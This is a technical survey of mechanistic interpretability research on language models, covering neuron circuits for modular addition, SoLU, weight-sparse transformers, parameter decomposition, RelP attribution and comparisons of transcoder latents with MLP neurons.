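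The model still uses circles to represent the sum, but they have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. On the circle with period 10, for example, 4, 14 and 24 are the same point. Feucht and colleagues located the circles with linear probes trained only on addition, then used the probes to change the represented sum in the other tasks. This usually changed the answer as predicted, but they had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal, and the intervention failed on some prompts.

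To find the neurons responsible, the researchers next measured what share of each layer-18 MLP neuron's output vector's length lies in the subspace that DAS had found for the answer. Only 28 of the 14,336 neurons (0.2%) scored above 0.4 for addition, and these included nearly all the neurons that scored above 0.4 for the other tasks. They then set either these 28 neurons or all the layer's other neurons to zero.

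| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition, 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Months, adding 1 to 12 | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays, adding 1 to 7 | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours, adding 1 to 24 | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this layer's contribution to the tasks, though both tests left the other layers intact. Accuracy is still well above chance without the 28 neurons, so the model has other ways of getting the answer. Most of the accuracy lost on addition came from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the cutoff of 0.4, chosen by eye, excluded some neurons with long periods.

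The neurons fall into six separate groups, one for each period. Each neuron's activation rises and falls with the sum at its group's period, and its output vector lies mainly in the plane of the circle with that period. Within a group, the output vectors add up like the arrows in a population vector. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, so the correct angle is 2/5 of a turn on the circle with period 5, 2/10 on the circle with period 10 and 2/20 on the circle with period 20. Each group's combined output points close to the correct angle on its circle, although no single neuron gives the answer.

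The gated MLP helps here because it can multiply. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, the gate vector responds mainly to one of the two inputs and the up vector to the other, at least for months, weekdays and hours. For example, one neuron's gate branch is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its up branch is active when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. Their product is large when both conditions hold. The product neuron that solves exclusive-or mixes its inputs in the same nonlinear way. The rules for the sine and cosine of a sum also need such products.

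The short periods make the answer precise. The numbers 13 and 14 are less than 4 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, but on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. Two neurons handle the period of 2. Their output vectors point in almost the same direction, but one always has a negative activation, so they have opposite effects on the answer, one for odd sums and one for even sums. Removing both neurons shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

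This is the best example so far of named neurons in a working language model that combine by a known rule into a population structure. But someone examining the neurons one at a time could easily have missed it. One neuron with period 10 responds similarly to seven months after June, seven hours after 06:00 and seventeen hours after 16:00. These seem unrelated until one notices that the sums are 13, 13 and 33, which all end in 3. Feucht and colleagues started from a subspace and worked down to the neurons.

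The researchers didn't study how later layers turn 14 into "February", and they tested only questions that count forwards. They also say they don't understand how the model numbers the days of the week. The copying experiments worked best if Monday counted as 5, while the experiments with probes worked best if Saturday counted as 0.

### From visible structure to use

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw partly on the history of neuroscience to propose principles for deciding what such experiments establish. One principle separates information a network represents from information it uses. GPT-2 has clearly visible circles of days and months but can't answer questions about days and months, so finding a circle isn't evidence that a model calculates with it.

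Causal relevance also differs from causal role. The circle at the starting month is causally relevant, because moving the activation to another month's point changes the answer. But the circle seems to identify the starting month, not carry out the addition. The experiments of Engels and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Feucht and colleagues, even though Engels and colleagues' results might have suggested that the addition was a rotation around the circle.

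Hu and colleagues use an example from zebra finches to show how an intervention can mislead. Briefly silencing one brain region stops the birds from singing, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden change also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals, so its immediate effect exaggerates the region's own contribution. In a language model, later components can instead compensate for the loss, like the surviving neuron in the earlier example of two neurons firing at 150 Hz, so accuracy without the 28 neurons may understate their role. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component is supposed to perform and testing predictions that don't also follow from rival explanations, as the experiment with sums of 9 and 21 did.

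They also advise researchers to treat the choice between neurons, latents and populations as a hypothesis, and to check the neighbouring levels, because the most stable level may not be the one where the research began. They cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that separately trained sparse autoencoders learned different latents that still spanned similar subspaces. Nobody yet knows whether the 28 neurons are stable in this sense, because Feucht and colleagues examined only one trained model.

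## Training for sparsity and decomposing weights, from late 2025

Sparse dictionaries and distributed alignment search leave a network unchanged and look for better units in its activations. Two more drastic approaches that researchers have tried are to train a network so that its neurons are easier to interpret, and to split up a trained network's weights instead of its activations.

### Softmax linear units

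An early version of the first approach changed only the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function in a transformer's MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a layer's list of inputs into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest inputs. SoLU multiplies each input by its share. For example, suppose a feature with its own neuron produces the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), and a feature spread over four neurons produces (2, 2, 2, 2). Both vectors have a length of 4. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which keeps almost all of its length, and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is a quarter as long as before.

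In blinded tests, SoLU raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis from 35% to 60%, although the gain was smaller in the largest models. By itself, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. The researchers restored the lost performance by following SoLU with LayerNorm, which rescales the whole vector to a standard size.

But LayerNorm probably also undid some of the benefit. If activations are small because a feature is spread over many neurons, LayerNorm enlarges them again, so later layers can still use a feature that is barely visible in the activations the researchers examined. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in theory and experiment, and concluded that SoLU may make some features easier to interpret by hiding others. The number of readable neurons doesn't measure how much is hidden in this way.

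### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI restricted the connections instead. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron has a weight for every coordinate of the residual stream. They trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few coordinates. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, down to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero could become nonzero again if a later step made it large enough. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

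These constraints give the residual stream a privileged basis, which it normally lacks, because rotating the stream would make the sparse matrices dense. Its individual coordinates can therefore be meaningful units, like neurons.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao's team tested them on 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they gave each node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a residual-stream coordinate at a point where a layer reads from or writes to the stream. Switching a node off fixed it at its average activation. The team then trained the switches, but not the model, to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for every node left on.

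The researchers measured a circuit's size by its number of nonzero connections. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary text. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where its sign determines the closing mark. Both neurons and the rule that combines them can be described briefly.

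A second circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If each bracket counts as 1, two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05. The researchers predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is better evidence for this explanation than the circuit's small size, because the researchers tested it on the full model.

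Some mixing remained after sparse training. Some nodes in these circuits also respond to other things, and on more complex tasks the models often still spread a concept over several nodes.

### Small circuits can be misleading

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) mostly reproduced the difference in circuit size with models trained on simple stories. In two of three tasks, the sparse models all had smaller circuits than the dense one, but in the third only some of them did.

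But the pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsensical task. In Drori's test, the task was to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, in sentences where the model would normally choose "he" or "she". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the normal task. Pruning can apparently assemble a mechanism that the model doesn't use if it has enough nodes to choose from.

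In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "When Mia was at the store, Leo urged" with the pronoun for the person named first, here "her". Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's also gave the right answer. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those sentences right.

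Drori set the removed nodes to zero, while Gao's team replaced them with averages. Circuits found using averages might have been more faithful, but they had about 100 nodes even for the simple task of choosing a pronoun. Drori blames the pruning and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The result still weakens the comparison of circuit sizes, because nobody has shown that sparse models keep their advantage under a stricter method.

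Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time across ordinary text. They set a weight to zero and found where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". To test the rule on new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied:

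recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

If removing the weight raises the loss by 10 units and restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the rise to 1, recovery is 0.9. A weight counted as interpretable if recovery was at least 0.75 and restoring it only where the rule did not apply recovered at most 0.25. The rule could apply to no more than half of the text. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that reliably passed on ten separate samples of text.

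| Model | Zero weights | Interpretable nonzero weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse, Python code | about 99% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | about 98% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | none required | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, varied text | none required | 0.4% |

One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers. Its nine input weights have separate rules, including rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. Describing the neuron as responding to numbers is accurate but leaves out this structure.

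The absolute percentages depend heavily on which language model writes the rules. The sparse models lead partly because each of their weights has a larger effect, while the effect of a single weight in a dense model is so small that noise easily obscures it. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights failed the test. A successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

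### What readable units cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this is because graphics processors are fast at multiplying full blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros save them little work. The researchers don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

For a model of fixed size, allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both. A wider model spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron needs fewer. This agrees with the theory of superposition. But the researchers couldn't go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

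Whether monosemantic neurons harm performance depends partly on what one holds constant. They seem to harm it for a fixed amount of compute, but wider models with the same number of nonzero weights can be both better and more readable. The results for SoLU without LayerNorm also suggest that monosemantic neurons harm performance. Hidden features make it hard to interpret the result for SoLU with LayerNorm, which seems to show that neurons can be made more readable without harming performance. Leavitt and Morcos found that rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy, but this is less relevant because they studied selectivity for classes of images.

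Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, got readable neurons without requiring sparsity. They trained each layer separately and gave each broad category of images its own group of neurons. Two language models judged that descriptions of 430 neurons fitted about 82–83% of the images that most activated those neurons. But the researchers had chosen these neurons because their top images were similar, so the result doesn't measure how readable a typical neuron is.

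Image classifiers trained from scratch with this method reached 75.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.9% for standard training. An earlier method that also trains layers separately reached 74.9%, so most of the gap probably comes from training layers separately rather than from making neurons monosemantic.

Mixture-of-experts layers might offer a kind of sparsity that takes less compute. Each layer contains many separate MLPs, called experts, but uses only a few for each token. Nearly all the weights within an expert can be nonzero, which suits current hardware. Gao's team suggests that leaving most experts unused might also make the network less likely to mix unrelated computations, but hasn't tested this. The team's sparse models used ordinary neurons rather than gated ones, each of which would have two sets of input weights to make sparse.

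### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

A sparse model would be more useful if it could help explain a dense model that people already have. Gao's team trained a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of a fixed dense model before every attention and MLP block. They penalised translation errors. They also ran hybrids that started in one model and finished in the other, and trained the sparse model to make the hybrids' predictions match the dense model's.

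They tested this on two four-layer models, one sparse and one dense. In the sparse model, they changed one coordinate that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on predicting a colon or a new line had a weaker effect.

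A bridge is a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so it can match one unit in the sparse model to a direction spread over many coordinates in the dense one. But the simple circuit is in the sparse model, and two successful changes don't show that the dense model carries out the same steps.

### Splitting up the weights

Even a perfect list of features wouldn't make a dense model's weights easy to interpret. An article in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, explains that because features in superposition overlap, two features that never interact on real data can have a large weight between them. Researchers call these interference weights. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post by one of the OpenAI researchers, presents their absence as the big advantage of sparse training,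 despite its "terrible cost".

Parameter decomposition tries to find the useful structure in a dense model's weights without retraining it. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple components:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each component has an input direction v and an output direction u. For an input x, it adds u, scaled by v · x, to the output. The matrix Δ contains whatever the components leave out.

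Suppose a layer's input is (1, 1) for text about dogs and (1, −1) for text about Tuesdays, and its weight matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). All four weights affect the output for both topics. But the matrix is the sum of two components, one with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and the other with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first component turns the dog input into (4, 4) and the Tuesday input into (0, 0). The second turns the Tuesday input into (2, −2) and the dog input into (0, 0). Only one component affects the output for each input, even though each component contributes to all four weights.

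There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) requires that the components add up to the original weights, that as few as possible are needed for any input, and that each is as simple as possible. An earlier version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, used components as large as the whole model, so it needed a lot of computation. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview with Sharkey, describes that version as a kind of "model unmerging". The 2025 methods were tested mostly on toy models.

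### Decomposing a language model

In 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire applied a stricter version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a whole language model. As Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, explain, a second network learns to predict how important each component is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies every component by a number m:

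W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

If a component's importance is 1, m must be 1 and the component stays intact. If its importance is 0, m can be anything from 0 to 1. The model's predictions should hardly change for any allowed choice. Training minimises five losses together:

| Loss | What it penalises |
| --- | --- |
| Leftover | A large Δ |
| Importance | Many important components per token |
| Frequency | Components that are important for many tokens |
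| Random ablation | Changed predictions when each m is random |
| Adversarial ablation | Changed predictions when a search picks the most damaging m values |

The last loss is the main addition. Suppose component A raises a token's logit by 5 and component B lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a method that always removes all "unimportant" components together could wrongly count both as unimportant. Removing only A lowers the logit by 5, and the search for damaging combinations is likely to find this. Drori did not test the pruned circuits this way.

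The same requirement discourages feature splitting. If VPD replaced one general component with many specialised copies, it would have to mark most of the copies as unimportant for any given token. The ablation tests would leave many of them switched on anyway, and together they would make the output far too large.

The Goodfire model has 67 million parameters, four layers and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. VPD had 38,912 components available across 24 attention and MLP matrices, but only 9,972 stayed alive. That count later became evidence in the dispute over superposition in neurons. On average, 205 components were important for each token. The number of live components stayed roughly constant when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original, whereas transcoders used more latents when given larger dictionaries.

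The components add up almost exactly to the original model. With all of them switched on and Δ left out, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. It rose to 2.84 when the unimportant components were randomly weakened, and to 2.99 when each component was scaled by its importance. The original model had reached a loss of about 2.99 after 9% of its training.

The adversarial results are weaker. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination, and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the predictions had collapsed. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant components therefore matter a lot. Braun and colleagues argue that no decomposition should have to survive an unlimited search, because the search can exploit random interference, but they can't yet say how much robustness is enough.

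The researchers illustrate the problem using the prompt "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When only six components are marked as important and the rest are removed, the probability rises to 0.895. The six seem to explain the prediction, with one group carrying the information that the princess is female and another responding to "lost". But when the search can partly restore the other components, the probability falls below 0.0005. A circuit of 150 components is much more robust, at 0.443, but the researchers didn't try to explain all of it.

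When the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, a language model spotted an unrelated example among a VPD component's inputs about as accurately as among a transcoder latent's. VPD used fewer active units than transcoders to reach the same loss, but not when all the methods had the same training objective.

VPD can also decompose attention layers, which has been difficult for sparse dictionaries. One pair of components makes several attention heads attend to recent tokens, and removing one of the pair greatly reduced that attention. Both components are active on nearly every token. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if all of them were always active.

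To test whether they could control the model, the researchers changed the output direction of a component that is active at the start of emoticons, so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The announcement of the work describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready" for larger models. That seems optimistic when a longer search can still break the decomposition of a model this small.

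### Components and neurons

A neuron's output weights form a component, with the neuron's axis as v and its output vector as u. Parameter decomposition can therefore find single neurons as well as components that span many neurons.

The output matrix of the four angle neurons has rows (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). We can split it into four components, one per neuron, or into two, one for the cosine of the angle and one for the sine. Both splits need two components for almost every angle, but each neuron's component is important for only half of the angles, while the sine and cosine components are important for nearly all of them. VPD's frequency penalty grows slightly faster than in proportion to how often a component is important, so it would favour the split into four.

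Components of an output matrix therefore connect the neuron and population levels, because neurons and population directions are two ways of splitting the same weights. This is harder for a whole MLP layer, because the contributions of the input matrix's components are added together before each neuron applies its nonlinearity. Suppose component A adds 2 to the input of a ReLU neuron and component B adds −3. The neuron's activation is 2 with A alone, 0 with B alone, and 0 with both, so adding the separate effects doesn't give the joint effect.

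Braun and colleagues haven't yet worked out general rules for these interactions, although their first measurements suggest they are simpler than they could have been. Their circuit diagrams show how strongly one component influences another on a given prompt, but can't be used to calculate the model's output. Until researchers can describe what happens at the neurons, parameter decomposition adds a third description of an MLP layer, closer to the original weights than a sparse dictionary is. Representing the months as a circle would also take at least two components, because each component has only one output direction, and researchers would still have to group the components correctly.

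## Circuits traced through the network's own neurons, 2026

Sparse dictionaries, sparse training and parameter decomposition are all based on the belief that the neurons of an ordinary language model are too mixed to be the parts of a circuit. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues argued that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage because researchers had measured the wrong numbers and ranked them with an imprecise method.

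### Before and after the down projection

Earlier studies that compared neurons with SAE latents as parts of circuits usually treated coordinates of the MLP layer's output as the "neurons". The layer produces this output by multiplying its hidden activations by W_down (the down projection), so the coordinates belong to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. When a single neuron fires, it adds its whole output vector, which in Llama 3.1 8B can change all 4,096 coordinates, so one neuron looks like thousands of small parts.

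Arora and colleagues built circuits directly from hidden activations in Llama 3.1 8B, using a subject–verb agreement task with four kinds of sentence. The simplest begin like "The parents", while in others, such as "The athlete that the managers like", a second noun comes between the subject and its verb. They counted the same neuron at two token positions as two units. For each kind of sentence, they scored every unit on 300 pairs that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. They put the highest-scoring units in the circuit and measured its faithfulness and completeness on 40 other pairs, replacing ablated activations with averages.

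Circuits made of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of output coordinates. The researchers found the same difference in two Gemma 2 models. Hidden activations also had more extreme scores, so a few neurons accounted for more of the effect. The top neurons were spread through the model's depth, while the top output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers.

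### Scoring neurons with RelP

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and ablating them one at a time would take far too long. Researchers instead estimate each neuron's effect from gradients, which measure how fast the model's output changes as an activation changes slightly. If a neuron's activation is v on the original sentence and v′ on its counterpart, its score is

score = (v − v′) × slope

The simplest method uses the slope at v, but the resulting score can be badly wrong if the slope changes between v and v′. Suppose v = 2, v′ = 6, and a later neuron computes ReLU(v − 3). The slope at 2 is 0, so the score is 0, although changing v to 6 would raise the later neuron's activation from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients, the usual remedy, averages the slope over many points between v′ and v. The slope is 1 for three-quarters of this range, so the average is 0.75, which gives the correct score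 of (2 − 6) × 0.75 = −3. But each point needs its own backward pass through the network, and Arora and colleagues used ten points.

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, introduced it under that name, and Arora's team developed the same method at about the same time. It computes the slope in a simplified copy of the model, in which most nonlinear steps become multiplication by a constant:

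- The rescaling step before each layer divides by the same number as in the original run.
- Attention heads keep the attention weights they had in the original run.
- SiLU(z) equals z × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and σ(z) stays fixed at its original value.

The remaining nonlinear step is the product of the gate and up branches in each neuron. For the example neuron with gate = (1, 0) and up = (0, 1), the input (2, 1) gives branch values of 2 and 1. Since σ(2) = 0.88, the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 1 = 1.76. Multiplying each branch's value by its gradient gives 1.76 for each branch, so the total is twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradients through this product, which gives each branch 0.88. Without this rule, credit would double each time a path passed through an MLP layer.

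RelP isn't always more accurate. It would also give a score of 0 in the ReLU example above, because the constant for an inactive ReLU is 0. The argument for RelP is mainly empirical. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared estimated effects with the measured effects of swapping activations, using 100 pairs of sentences about one person giving something to another. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with simple gradients and 0.956 with RelP. But on a benchmark that scores whole attention heads and MLP layers in Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues found that RelP's average error was no lower than that of a simple gradient method.

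The simplified copy is used only to choose the neurons. Faithfulness and completeness are measured with ablations in the original model, so a bad approximation would produce a bad circuit rather than a misleading score. But RelP holds attention weights fixed, so, like attribution graphs built from transcoders, it doesn't show how the model computes those weights.

### A circuit of 200 neurons

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject–verb agreement. Circuits of SAE latents needed about as many units, even though they could also include the SAE's error term. Neurons need no error term because they are part of the original model. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were somewhat larger than the SAE circuits, and RelP, the better scoring method, closed this remaining gap.

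Arora and colleagues also found small circuits of neurons when they scored the neurons without paired sentences, using zero in place of v′. This matters because ordinary text rarely comes with a matching sentence that differs in only one respect. They then scored the connections between the top 1,000 neurons. Keeping a tenth of the possible connections preserved over 80% of the behaviour.

A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. The researchers examined one circuit of 500 units using descriptions that a language model had written for every neuron. The description of one neuron in layer 17 mentions words for "qualities or categories", but the inputs that activate it most are plural nouns in several languages, which is what the task requires. A neuron in layer 30 activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns, so a single label for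 it would have to cover both.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues next repeated Lindsey's study of how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, using the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of transcoder latents in Claude. They kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits, but removed 12 by hand because they appeared in every circuit at many token positions. From the remaining 257 neurons, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions.

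The 23 neurons fall into the same six groups Lindsey's team found: six neurons for "capital", six for "state", two for Dallas, two for Texas, four for saying a capital and three for saying "Austin". Some labels are imprecise. One of the Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the Austin neurons mainly to words ending in "un".

To test the groups, the researchers multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. The model's top answer changed for every group except "state", and it changed in the way the group's label would suggest. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of just one neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state. That neuron's description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals.

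These experiments support the idea that the model identifies the state before the capital and that particular neurons carry each step. They are weaker evidence that the whole circuit is readable. The researchers chose fewer than a tenth of the traced neurons, partly because their descriptions made sense, and set the strength of the intervention separately for each group. The tests show that the groups influence the answer, but not how much of the calculation the 23 neurons account for.

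For addition, the researchers searched for neurons that contribute to the answer only when the sum ends in a certain digit, and found at least one for each of the ten digits. One neuron contributed more to the answer for a random sum ending in 7 than for a random sum ending in another digit 99% of the time. Its automatic description is about years in texts on US presidents and historical timelines. Like Feucht's 28 addition neurons, it is easy to miss unless you already suspect the right variable. For questions about opposites in nine languages, the researchers found neurons for the language, for concepts such as "hot", and for qualities such as temperature, but no single neuron for "opposite".

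Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for principled ways to group neurons and for better automatic descriptions. They also say that their software uses computing hardware inefficiently, although it doesn't need to load any SAEs.

### Neurons on tests designed for sparse autoencoders

A few months earlier, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, had tested neurons on SAEBench, the benchmark collection that Chanin later audited. They scored either all the neurons in a layer or only the ten with the largest activations for each token, setting the rest to zero. One researcher also looked at the ten strongest examples for 50 units of each kind, without knowing which kind they were. The table shows results for the middle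 layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Units | Description score | Concept detection | Readable units, out of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE latents | 0.782 | 0.846 | 15 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.790 | 0.854 | 27 |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 14 |
| Top ten neurons | 0.772 | 0.768 | 18 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 0.798 | not tested |

The description score measures how well a language model can predict from a short description whether a unit is active. Keeping only the top ten neurons nearly closed the gap with SAEs on this score, which suggests that much of the difficulty in describing neurons comes from their weak activations. But those ten neurons account for only 16% of the variance in the layer's output.

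Concept detection measures how accurately a classifier can recognise a concept from a few units. Neurons with random weights did better than the top ten neurons of the trained model, so the test is weak evidence about whether the units have meanings. The title's "nearly as interpretable" is a relative claim, since human raters found most SAE latents and most neurons unreadable. Transcoders had the most readable units, but 16 of the 27 responded to superficial patterns such as a particular word or punctuation mark.

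Ye and colleagues also compared the output directions of 16,384 transcoder latents with the output vectors of the layer's neurons, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Only 3.2% of the latents had a similarity above 0.9 with any neuron, and 66% had none above 0.3. The researchers couldn't tell whether the unmatched latents were simpler pieces of what the neurons do or artifacts of the transcoder.

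### Transcoder latents that match neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski studied 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They reached a more striking conclusion about the overlap, partly because they counted how often latents fire, not only how many there are.

A latent has one input direction and is never negative, whereas a gated neuron has two input vectors and can have either sign. To compare them, the researchers split each neuron in two. When the gate branch is large, SiLU(z) is close to z, so

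activation ≈ (gate · h) × (up · h)

slope ≈ (up · h) gate + (gate · h) up

If the two dot products are about equal in size, the slope points along up + gate when the activation is positive and along up − gate when it is negative. The example neuron with gate = (1, 0) and up = (0, 1) therefore becomes two units. One responds to inputs along (1, 1) and adds the neuron's output vector, and the other responds to inputs along (1, −1) and adds the opposite vector. For each token, the researchers kept only the k largest activations in the layer, with k usually between 32 and 128.

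They call a latent a neuron feature if its input and output directions each have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding directions of a single neuron. A similarity of 0.7 means an angle of about 45 degrees, which is far closer than expected by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but not an exact match.

Two-thirds of the way through the smallest Gemma 3 model, 5.9% of latents were neuron features by the 0.6 threshold, but they accounted for 57.9% of all latent activations. In the largest, with 27 billion parameters, the shares were 37.1% and 82.8%. Neuron features make up a larger share of activations than of latents because they fire, on average, over ten times as often as other latents. Under the stricter threshold of 0.7, averaged over the later half of each model, neuron features accounted for more than half of activations in 7 of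 the 13 transcoders, and the share ranged from 14% to 59%.

### Which latents are real?

If a latent corresponds to something in the model, a second transcoder trained from a different random start should learn it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one late layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the latents that had a close match in the other run.

| Latents in dictionary | Recurring latents | Recurring neuron features | Share |
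| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 48% |

A dictionary 30 times larger had only about twice as many recurring latents. Most recurring latents were neuron features, except in the largest dictionary. But this result comes from TopK transcoders and doesn't hold for every design. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 latents had about 67,000 recurring latents and only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four-fifths of its recurring latents were not neuron features. The researchers do not explain these latents.

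Their second test measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the MLP layer and the transcoder. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, a Google transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored about the same, while all its other latents together scored about 0.05. In late layers, keeping an equal number of the layer's own neurons did at least as well as the full transcoder.

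This is good evidence that the other latents don't reproduce the layer's calculation in detail. But the test suits neuron features particularly well, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of terms for individual neurons. It also covers only tiny changes to the input, so a latent that correctly summarises the joint effect of ten neurons over a larger change could score badly. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge they didn't test larger interventions.

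They also found that many of the other latents in TopK transcoders had barely moved from their random starting directions, with a median similarity of 0.48. But in a JumpReLU transcoder, most latents that were ever active had moved a long way. When the researchers started TopK training from neuron directions instead, the share of latents whose input direction resembled a neuron's (similarity above 0.5) rose from 11% to 92%, with little effect on reconstruction. A latent's weights are therefore an unreliable guide to what it has learned, which weakens any definition based on weights, including the definition of a neuron feature.

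A further experiment shows that even units known to exist are hard to recover. The researchers trained a new MLP layer to imitate an existing one with the same design and number of neurons. Only 72.6% of the original neurons had a match in the new layer. A new layer a quarter as wide represented some of the original neurons jointly, with no single neuron to match them. So a unit may exist in the model even if a transcoder fails to find it or spreads it over several latents.

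### Where transcoders do better

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested the neurons and transcoders as replacements for the MLP layers. Keeping only the top neurons of Gemma 3 4B left a fraction of variance unexplained above 1, which is worse than always predicting the mean. After the researchers trained a linear correction for each layer's output, the model's predictions were closer to the original's, by KL divergence, than with transcoders. The transcoders still reconstructed the layers' outputs much better. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter for the model's behaviour. But the comparison of predictions favours the neurons, because the researchers trained the correction directly to match the original model's predictions.

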